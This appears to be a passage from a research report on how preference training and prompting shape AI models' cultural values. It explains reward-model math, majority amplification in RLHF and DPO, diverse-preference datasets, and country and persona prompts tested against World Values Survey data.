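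The 2022 figures on InstructGPT's contractors are easy to misread. Chalkidis says that 53 percent of them were in Southeast Asia, but 53 percent is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Kirk and colleagues list the contractors' nationalities as their countries of residence. OpenAI's only statement about where the contractors lived was that most were in the United States or Southeast Asia.

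Preference data can also influence models other than the one they were made for. Anthropic publicly released comparisons made by a few dozen Americans, and Meta included them in the training data for the reward models that helped shape its Llama 2 assistant.

Companies increasingly replace human judgments with those of language models. In Anthropic's version, called Constitutional AI, a model generates the feedback by following a written list of principles. Who writes the principles therefore matters more. Chalkidis found no explicit statement about who chose the goals in half of the cases, but concludes that the development teams most likely did so in every case.

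Members of the public have had some say in how assistants should behave. Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from a 2024 study, done with the company, whose participants asked for it. OpenAI ran a public survey called "collective alignment" in 2025. It has since revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

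Public consultations can improve such rules, but they don't identify who decides whether a particular response follows the rules. Their results also depend on who takes part. A company that consults the public in English, through the platforms where it finds annotators, will mostly hear from people similar to those annotators.

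## How preference training loses differences among respondents

Recruiting annotators from more countries wouldn't by itself widen the range of values in an assistant's answers. The standard method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines all annotators' choices into one reward model and then trains the assistant on that model's scores. Differences between annotators can disappear at both steps. The data may also never capture those differences if annotators have to choose between responses too similar to reveal their values.

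### From choices to a single score

A reward model gives each response a score, r. To train it on people's choices, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. At a gap of 0, A wins half the time, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favor of A by e, about 2.7.

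Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average log-loss. Suppose a user asks whether to move back home to care for a parent. Response A encourages the move, response B advises against it, and 80 percent of annotators prefer A. The average log-loss is −0.8 ln(P) − 0.2 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A. It is lowest when P is 0.8. At that value, the odds of choosing A are 4 to 1, and the gap between the two scores is ln 4, or about 1.39.

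Two different populations produce this same gap. In one, every annotator picks A four times out of five. In the other, four fifths of the annotators always pick A and one fifth always pick B, perhaps because they come from a country where most people prefer B. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the standard formula assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences, so it treats the second population like the first. Telling the two populations apart requires several judgments from each annotator and a record of who made each one.

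Many datasets have already lost some of the disagreement by this point. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, object that the major public preference datasets either use one annotator per comparison or reduce several annotators' choices to one label. They cite an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples, and less than a quarter of that disagreement was plain error. If five annotators judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, a population split 80/20 will appear to be split about 94/6, and the score gap will double to 2.79.

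### From a score to the assistant's answers

If developers trained the assistant only to maximize its score, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring response every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this holds even if just 51 percent of annotators prefer that response. In practice, developers also penalize the assistant for moving away from the model it started as, mainly so that it doesn't exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training then maximizes

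average score − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. It is 0 when the two models are identical. The number β sets the penalty's weight.

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the distribution on the right the target. Substituting it into the objective gives β ln(Z) − β × KL(new model, target). The first term is a constant, and the second is always negative unless the new model equals the target, so the target is the best the model can do. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, but it has the same solution.

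When there are only two responses, Z cancels out and the odds of A over B become

new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β).

With a gap of ln 4, the last factor is 4^(1/β). If the starting model gives both responses equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 80 percent of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, the factor is 4^10, and the odds of A are 1,048,576 to 1. A view held by one annotator in five would then appear about once in a million answers. Imai, Heydari and colleagues use 0.1 as a common default for DPO in *MixDPO* (2026). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that both standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude. The effect is much weaker when opinion is almost evenly divided. At a β of 0.1, a 51/49 split becomes about 60/40.

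Raising β to 1 isn't a reliable solution, because starting models are rarely equally likely to give either response. The table shows how often the trained model would give response A if 80 percent of annotators prefer it.

| Starting model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 10% of the time | 31% | 64% | 99.999% |
| 1% of the time | 4% | 14% | 99.99% |

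A large β preserves the starting model's bias and a small one nearly eliminates the minority's answer. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bias remains even if the reward model represents the annotators perfectly. When the starting model almost never gives one of the responses, training with the penalty may leave that response as rare as before, which they call preference collapse. (The term has a second use. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies it to training without any penalty, where the top-scoring response takes all the probability.)

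The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution of answers and that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers often stop training sooner, which reduces the bias without removing its source. Xiao and colleagues found very lopsided starting probabilities in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, but these were probabilities of particular texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses. A model may be a hundred times more likely to produce one text than another and still express the two opinions equally often, because each opinion can be worded in thousands of ways.

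*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* traces the problem to the penalty's two simultaneous effects, which are to keep the model close to its starting point and to keep its answers varied. The paper proposes weighting each effect separately. With a weight of 0.1 on closeness and 1 on variety, a model that initially answered A 1 percent of the time would end up doing so 72 percent of the time, much nearer to the annotators' 80 percent. Xiao and colleagues remove the closeness effect altogether, which in theory reproduces the 80/20 split from any starting point. When they tried this, OPT-1.3B produced text that barely resembled human language, because nothing kept its sentences sensible. A modified version restores the pull toward the starting model for texts to which that model assigns low probability. Compared with standard training, it reduced the mismatch with the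 reward model by 29 percent for Llama and 41 percent for OPT.

Reproducing the annotators' proportions is not always good for users, though. Suppose 80 percent of both annotators and users prefer answer A, the rest prefer B, and the assistant can't tell which a user prefers. Always answering A suits 80 percent of users, while answering A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time suits only 68 percent on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The proportions matter if the assistant is meant to show the range of opinion or simulate a population. To give more users an answer they agree with, it needs information about each user or has to present both views.

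### What a few annotators from a new country change

Suppose a company has 1,000 annotators, of whom 800 prefer A. It then recruits 50 people from a country that was not represented, and all 50 prefer B. Support for A falls from 80 to 76 percent, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.16. If the assistant was equally likely to give A or B before training, and β is 0.1, it will favor A by about 113,000 to 1 instead of a million to 1, a difference users would not notice. To produce a tie, the company would have to recruit 600 people who all prefer B, instead of 50.

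Preference training would lose these differences even if the annotators matched the world's population. Fewer than one in a hundred would be Kenyan, and on any question where Kenyans disagree with most other people, the assistant would give the majority's answer.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has no information about which comparisons came from the new country. If Kenyan annotators write in Swahili or mention Nairobi, a reward model can learn to score responses to such requests differently, and a few thousand Kenyan comparisons could noticeably change those scores. The loss is greatest when people from different countries make the same request in the same words.

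*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's country, their mood or the instructions they received. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

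The Borda count doesn't always favor the majority's first choice. Suppose 55 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C in 55 percent of comparisons, for an average of 55 percent. B beats A 45 percent of the time and C every time, for an average of 72.5 percent, so the reward model scores B highest. That may well be the better outcome, since nobody ranks B last. But A would have won if C had not been among the candidates, so the choice of which responses people compare can decide which view the assistant learns.

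Pooling also ignores how much an answer matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These students prefer answers without information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. If this information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80 percent of users and 10 points better for the rest, answers that include it are 1.2 points better on average but lose 80 percent of the comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticizes choices between two responses because they don't record how strong a preference is or the reason for it. They also don't separate what annotators want for themselves from what they think would be good for the public.

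Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only comparisons, without the hidden context, can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited samples. Under mild conditions, the pooled ranking is correct if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. Carelessness might roughly fit that description, but cultural differences don't, because someone who likes one religious answer more than the average person does will probably like other religious answers more too.

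Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one number. A wide range suggests that some unrecorded factor is affecting people's choices. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method attributed 11 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context when the model trained only on helpfulness judgments, 23 percent when it trained only on harmlessness judgments, and 47 percent when it trained on both. The method can therefore detect a hidden difference in instructions. It might also detect cultural differences, but the researchers didn't test that. The ranges also need careful interpretation, because *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that different combinations of average and spread can imply identical choices. For example,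 an average gap of 1 between two responses' scores, with a spread of 1, predicts that 84 percent of people will choose the higher-scoring response, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 2.

### How a minority fares when two groups disagree

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyzed what pooling costs a particular group. They first show that the pooled preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. From this they derive a minimum distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model that fits the group:

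distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D.

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how much more the group differs from the others than the others differ among themselves, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe a response. A second theorem extends the result from the reward model to the assistant. The proofs assume that each score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and they apply only to groups distinct enough for ε to be positive.

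Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. What it rules out is one scoring rule that suits every group perfectly, which is hardly surprising. The formula is more interesting for how slowly the minimum falls as a group grows. Raising a country's share of the data from 1 to 5 percent lowers it by only about 4 percent. (The actual distance could shrink faster, because the formula gives only a lower limit.)

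They also used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49 percent, no better than chance. At ten to one it was 42 percent. Most of the drop therefore occurred by the time one group was twice as large, as one would expect if the reward model predicts the larger group's choice wherever the two conflict. Real groups agree on many things, so they would probably lose less accuracy than the simulated ones.

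Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the assistant to raise whichever group's score is currently lowest. In a test on one pair of groups, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting assistant's answers beat the starting model's 57.5 percent of the time by the first group's tastes and 60 percent by the second's. An assistant trained on pooled data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one won 55 and 45 percent of the time. With pooled data from equal groups, the figures were 56 and 52 percent, which is a fairer comparison because the alternative also seems to have been trained on equal groups. The improvement is modest, and the test used only 50 prompts.

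The worst-off rule gives no weight to group size, so it protects small countries but also small groups with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of a similar danger in rules that account for how strongly people feel. The data don't determine which groups should count, so someone has to decide.

### When all the options are alike

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that standard preference datasets often don't give annotators a choice between differing values. Their example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. If every candidate response is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best secular one, and the dataset will record a preference for it.

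To find out how much people differ, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples representative of each country by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests for things like travel tips or help with writing, in a local language, and chose among four responses to each. One response was the default answer of Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced.

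Most of the opposing pairs came from two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the WVS. The first contrasts traditional and religious values with secular-rational ones. The second contrasts survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, with self-expression. In all five countries, most participants were near the middle on both dimensions, but substantial numbers fell into each of the four combinations of extremes. The countries differed little from one another, although they differ more on WVS questions such as the importance of religion. Everyday requests may not involve the subjects that divide countries most.

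The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the answers expressed secular and self-expressive values. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, so the models did not cover most of the human range. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

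Some of the variation among people is probably chance. Each participant saw only about seven requests on each dimension, and someone choosing at random among the three selected responses would typically get a score about 0.15 away from the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale. The models' scores averaged many more answers, and chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model, as developers do to create options for annotators, the four included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time.

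A second experiment tested whether more diverse annotators would help. The researchers took the requests from PRISM and replaced the human judgments with those of GPT-4o, which they told to favor one value consistently, as a pool made up entirely of traditionalists would. They then trained two Llama models on these choices, using four methods that included DPO. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the trained models expressed the favored value hardly more often than before. Even a pool of traditionalists could not teach a model traditional values, because almost none of the responses they could choose from expressed those values.

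Zhang and colleagues remedied this by asking a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60 percent of sets included a traditional answer and 53 percent included a survival-oriented one. One model with this instruction provided more useful variety than 21 models without it. Models fine-tuned on choices among these responses beat their original versions on the favored value in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, instead of roughly half.

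Human annotators would probably produce lower success rates than these. GPT-4o judged answers only on their values, whereas people also care whether an answer is clear and useful. GPT-4o also evaluated the trained models, so some of the success may reflect what GPT-4o labels as traditional. Religious comfort written by a secular-leaning model may strike religious people as a caricature.

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to create the Community Alignment dataset, in which people made all the choices. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among three deliberately different responses and a default answer from Llama, then continued the conversation for up to three more turns. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

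The dataset also keeps much of the information that pooling discards. Each choice is linked to an annotator, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement about the same prompt directly instead of inferring it from answers to different prompts. Annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in their own words.

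### The reasons people give for their choices

People may prefer a response for reasons other than the values it expresses, so their explanations matter. Yao and colleagues examined these explanations in PRISM, using only the conversations in which participants had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial subject. A language model classified the reasons in each participant's written feedback, which could include more than one. Only 11.4 percent of the feedback cited agreement with values, while 55.7 percent cited helpfulness, 29.5 percent factual accuracy and 17.4 percent fluency.

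Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that feedback may rarely mention values because the responses being compared are too similar. To check this, Yao and colleagues estimated how much the chosen and rejected responses differed in the values they expressed. Feedback cited values in 5.7 percent of cases in the most similar quarter of pairs, and in 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 percent in the increasingly different quarters that followed. People seem to need some difference before they mention values, but beyond that point a larger difference didn't make them mention values more. Even the most different pairs in PRISM may have been fairly similar compared with the hand-picked responses in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

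People don't always know or state why they prefer something, and PRISM generally asked for feedback on a whole conversation rather than on each choice. Someone who calls an answer "helpful" may mean it gave advice they agree with. The 11.4 percent is therefore best read as the share who mentioned values, and the share whose values affected their choice could be much higher.

Choices that annotators make for reasons other than values weaken the signal about their values. Suppose values decide 11.4 percent of choices, and 80 percent of those go to the traditional response. If the remaining choices are evenly split between traditional and secular responses, the traditional response wins only 53 percent of all comparisons. Adding annotators would measure that 53 percent more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal that 80 percent of the choices based on values were traditional. If secular responses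 happened to be better written, the reward model could even learn to favor secular values from people who were rewarding good prose. Asking annotators separately about values and quality would avoid this confusion but make the task longer.

### Modeling how strongly people prefer a response

Imai and colleagues try to preserve some of the differences during training with a variant of DPO called MixDPO. In ordinary DPO, the predicted probability that someone prefers A to B is

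P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where d is how much more training has raised the log probability of A than that of B. A larger β means that people respond more decisively to a given difference, and ordinary DPO uses the same β for every comparison. MixDPO assumes that β varies, learns its distribution during training, and averages P over that distribution. It needs no information about who the annotators are. Imai and colleagues tried two shapes for the distribution, the lognormal and the gamma, which added about 2 and 10 percent to training time.

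They trained two small models on PRISM, on the English part of Community Alignment, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which they treated as the least varied of the three. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the same model's answers before preference training. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
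|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Imai and colleagues conclude that MixDPO helps most when preferences are varied. This holds for Pythia, which gained up to 11.2 points on PRISM. For Llama, however, the lognormal version gained about as much on Anthropic's data as on PRISM and almost nothing on Community Alignment. The gamma version did worse than DPO on Anthropic's data, by 11 and 17 points, although in theory MixDPO should behave like DPO when preferences are uniform. On Community Alignment, every version of Pythia lost to the untrained model more often than it won.

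The win rates are also weak evidence about diversity, since they reflect a single judge's taste. A more relevant measure is how strongly the trained model favors the responses that annotators chose. In tests with Pythia on PRISM, MixDPO improved this measure for every demographic group the researchers examined. It raised the average that counts every group equally without lowering the average over all comparisons.

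The learned spread of β could be a useful measure of a dataset. It shrank quickly on Anthropic's data and stayed wider on PRISM and Community Alignment, which fits Anthropic's narrower pool of annotators. Yet Siththaranjan and colleagues found much hidden disagreement in the same Anthropic data when they combined the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The two results are compatible if annotators were similarly decisive but disagreed about which response was better.

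MixDPO can't represent that second kind of disagreement. Because β is always positive, the formula makes every annotator more likely than not to prefer the same answer, and only the size of that probability varies. If a fifth of annotators prefer B, MixDPO treats them as people who lean weakly toward A and sometimes choose B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences and not in their direction. Two countries with opposite views on caring for aging parents differ in direction. A method that learned both countries' views would also need a way to use them, because training that accounts for diversity can still end by selecting one answer for everyone, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues.

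## Asking a model to answer as people from another country

Preference training tends to leave an assistant with one default answer for everyone. The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt whom it should represent. This requires no further training, so anyone can try it, even on models with private weights. It can help only if the model has already learned something about those people and the prompt gets it to use what it learned.

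### Ways to tell a model whom to represent

A user can write "I am from Egypt" without telling the model how to use that fact. The user can instead request role-play, with "Answer as if you are from Egypt", or a prediction, with "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" Researchers can also describe a particular person. Wang and colleagues put demographic facts from survey records into prompts such as "You are a 31-year-old Australian woman". Other prompts describe the person's beliefs, for instance that God is very important in their life.

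Researchers can check a forecast against survey results, but it is a matter of judgment whether an assistant should change its advice when it learns that a user is Egyptian, since that user may disagree with most Egyptians. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), training on human ratings may encourage stereotyping in such cases. This training rewards answers that the user will probably like, and a model may produce them by assuming that the user holds their group's most common view. A demographic label can also steer a model toward text about a topic such as race or gender, instead of text by members of the group.

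### Early tests of country prompts

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model from Anthropic 2,556 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center, a collection they called GlobalOpinionQA. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the researchers asked it how someone from China or Russia would respond, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

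The prompt could also make the model less accurate on single questions, such as whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent of Russians. When asked how a Russian would answer, it chose that option 73.9 percent of the time, so its estimate went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. Americans chose "morally unacceptable" about as often as Russians did, so the stereotype of Russians as conservative did not improve the estimate.

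In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested country prompts for 107 countries and territories, and they later extended the study to newer models. They used ten survey questions to place each country on a map whose axes are the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. By default, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. When the researchers told the model to answer as an average person born and living in each country, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer to those of 71 percent of the countries.

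The effect varied widely between countries. Jordan's distance fell to 0.36, while Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Finland had little to gain, because a model that is off by 1.57 on average after prompting will usually do worse on a country where it started so close. The 71 percent therefore partly reflects how many countries started far from the model's default. Taiwan is a clearer failure, since it started at an average distance of 2.40 and ended at 3.94.

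Better prompts reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software that automatically searches for the best-scoring instructions. These instructions often worked better than a handwritten country prompt, with large gains for many African, Asian and Latin American countries, but the model's answers remained far off for a few countries.

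### Comparing the wordings on newer models

Most studies use only one kind of prompt, so their results don't show how much the wording matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of prompt on the same 101 WVS questions. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 combinations of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

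The researchers asked each question in the local language in four ways: with no mention of a country, with the user's country stated, as role-play, and as a forecast. They measured, mostly with the Wasserstein distance, how far the model's answers were from those of people interviewed in that language and country. Each prompt's score is the distance for the plain English question minus the distance for that prompt, so a positive score means that the prompt moved the model closer to the real population. The largest possible distance is 1.

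| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the models did best with forecasts, while Claude did about equally well with all three ways of naming the country. Forecasts worked better than role-play in all 13 settings for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful, because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79 percent of the forecast questions, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.4. It often refused in Arabic, and the questions it refused may have been harder than average.

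Every prompt, including those that asked for a forecast, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view". This contradicts a request for a forecast, so if it had any effect, it probably made the forecasts worse. The forecasts may have had an advantage because companies train assistants to be careful about the opinions they endorse, and a forecast lets a model state an opinion without endorsing it. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

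Most of the distance remained even with the best prompts. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because the researchers collected one answer per question, setting and prompt, and a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. On the importance of religion, for example, the best single answer for Americans, "rather important", is still 0.32 away from the real percentages.

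The scoring method also affects the comparison between countries. The prompts helped most in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least in Britain, Canada and the United States, where GPT-5.4's forecasts gained only 0.010 to 0.025. The researchers attribute this to models handling large, well-known cultural contrasts better than small ones. But gains could also be smaller in some countries because people there disagree more with each other. If a model switches from "not very important" to the best available answer on religion, its score rises by about 0.05 for Americans and nearly 0.6 for Moroccans, because almost all Moroccans chose the same option. Low scores in divided countries are therefore weak evidence that a model knows little about them. However, Qwen's forecasts had negative scores in Britain, Canada and the United States, so the prompts did move its answers in the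 wrong direction there.

Results varied as much by topic as by country. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science. The models did worst on trust in institutions, fair elections and some aspects of democracy, and Qwen's forecasts on these subjects were slightly worse than its default answers. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians trust institutions far more than they do, and it missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Few people could guess which of two countries trusts its institutions more, though many could guess that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians.

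### Personas built from survey answers

A country's name gives a model no information about how the country's people differ from each other. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes simulated people by values taken from real respondents. A language model first turns each possible answer to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a sentence beginning with "You". A persona consists of the sentences that match one respondent's answers.

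The sentences have to be narrow because someone who opposes homosexuality, for example, may hold liberal views on other subjects. The researchers therefore told the model that wrote the sentences to guard against inferring a person's other views from a single one. Without this instruction, the predictions made with the personas were less accurate.

To simulate Moldova, for example, the researchers sample Moldovan respondents, build a persona from each, and ask the model a new question once per persona. They then average the probabilities the model gives to each answer across the personas. The mix of values in the simulated population therefore comes from the survey, and the model only has to predict how someone with those values would answer the new question.

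The test of value personas used 12 models and 35 other World Values Survey (WVS) questions. Nine of the ten test places lie at the outer edge of the cultural map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan), and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The error was the difference between the predicted and real average answers, as a share of the scale's length. For most combinations of model and country, value personas had a smaller error than a generic prompt, a country prompt or demographic personas. Predictions improved most for countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana, which considerably narrowed the gap in accuracy between them and countries like the United Kingdom.

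Adding a person's nationality improved predictions a lot for demographic personas but only a little for value personas, so the ten answers seem to convey most of what a model would infer from nationality. Written descriptions worked better than a plain list of the same answers. Each of the ten questions improved predictions on average, but not everywhere. For example, the question about whether people put material security or self-expression first made predictions better for Japan and Sweden but worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

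The wording of the instructions mattered less in the study by Abels and colleagues than in the one by Wedgwood and colleagues. Abels and colleagues tried more than a dozen versions, including one that asked for a prediction, and the best was a role-play instruction that told the model to adopt the persona's values as its own. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, forecasts had a large advantage over role-play only for GPT-5.4.

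Some of the test questions are close to the ten used to build the personas. For example, it is easy to predict whether someone is religious from their answer about how important God is to them. This overlap can't explain the whole improvement, since value personas beat country prompts on most questions. But the researchers compared their method only with other prompts. Jiang and colleagues found that a simple search for similar respondents predicted answers almost as well as a fine-tuned model. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell how much the language model contributes beyond the survey answers it is given.

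### Restoring the spread of answers

Value personas produced more varied answers than country prompts did, but still much less variety than real people show. The usual way to add variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more equal. On an ordered scale this also pulls the average answer toward the middle. Abels and colleagues prevent this with a second adjustment:

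new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr).

Here p is the model's probability for an answer, r is that answer's position on the scale, and T is the temperature. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A computer searches for the β that returns the average to its original value. The table shows the calculation for an invented prediction on a four-point scale.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Variance |
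|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 5% | 80% | 10% | 5% | 2.15 | 0.33 |
| Temperature of 2 | 13.5% | 54% | 19% | 13.5% | 2.33 | 0.76 |
| Temperature of 2, average restored | 18% | 57% | 16% | 9% | 2.15 | 0.67 |

The variance doubles while the average stays the same. The researchers chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to real answers on all the other questions. The simulated populations were then about as varied as the real ones.

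Calibration can't correct a wrong average. Ziaei's fine-tuned model predicted 1 ("never") for every Kenyan on the question about wife-beating, so calibration that keeps the average at 1 would leave every answer at 1. Calibration also doesn't show which people hold the less common views, and Abels and colleagues claim accuracy only for populations.

The method's main limitation is that it requires survey data from the country it simulates. Someone with Ghana's survey file already has Ghanaians' answers to the 35 test questions, so the method is useful mainly for questions that nobody has asked there. A small survey might be enough, because most of the improvement came from relatively few personas. The data may also be old. Ghana isn't in the most recent joint file of the WVS and the European Values Study, so its personas must come from an earlier survey. For a country that has never been surveyed,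 researchers would have to use respondents from another country.

### How simulated communities differ from real ones

A simulation can match a country's average and still represent some of its people much better than others. Yao and colleagues examined this with their participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They tested general models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with regional and specially adapted ones. In some prompts they asked for the values widely shared in a culture, and in others they gave a real participant's demographic profile and asked for that person's own view.

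Both kinds of role-play brought the models' questionnaire answers closer to those of the real community. But answers varied less between simulated demographic profiles than between the matching groups of real people. The demographic prompts used a low temperature, which may have reduced the variety somewhat, although it wouldn't explain why the models favored certain groups. Simulated people resembled participants aged 18 to 44 more than those aged 45 and over. In Singapore, they resembled Chinese, Malay and Indian participants more than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians. (The smaller groups' averages are also less certain, so part of that difference could be chance.)

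In nearly all the cultures tested, the simulations were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what they believed themselves, even though the demographic prompts explicitly asked for a personal view. Models learn from text, and people write a good deal about what their society expects. Someone who quietly disagrees with a custom may never write about it. If so, role-play would tend to reproduce what people think others in their country value instead of what they actually value.

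Even when role-play improved the models' questionnaire answers, it did not consistently bring the models closer to participants in how they ranked the values that mattered in concrete dilemmas. A company that tests its country prompts only on survey questions could therefore overestimate how much the prompts improve the advice users receive.

### Is the knowledge missing or unexpressed?

When a model answers badly for a country, it may have too little information about the people there, or it may have the information but not use it. Better prompts can solve only the second problem.

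Much of the information models hold about national averages clearly goes unused by default. GPT-4o couldn't have moved so close to Jordan on the cultural map without some information about Jordanians. GPT-5.4's forecasts were more accurate than its role-play, though both prompts named the same country. The prompt's language also matters. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), country prompts reduced the models' distance from Americans and Chinese by 18.7 percent in English but only 4.9 percent in Chinese.

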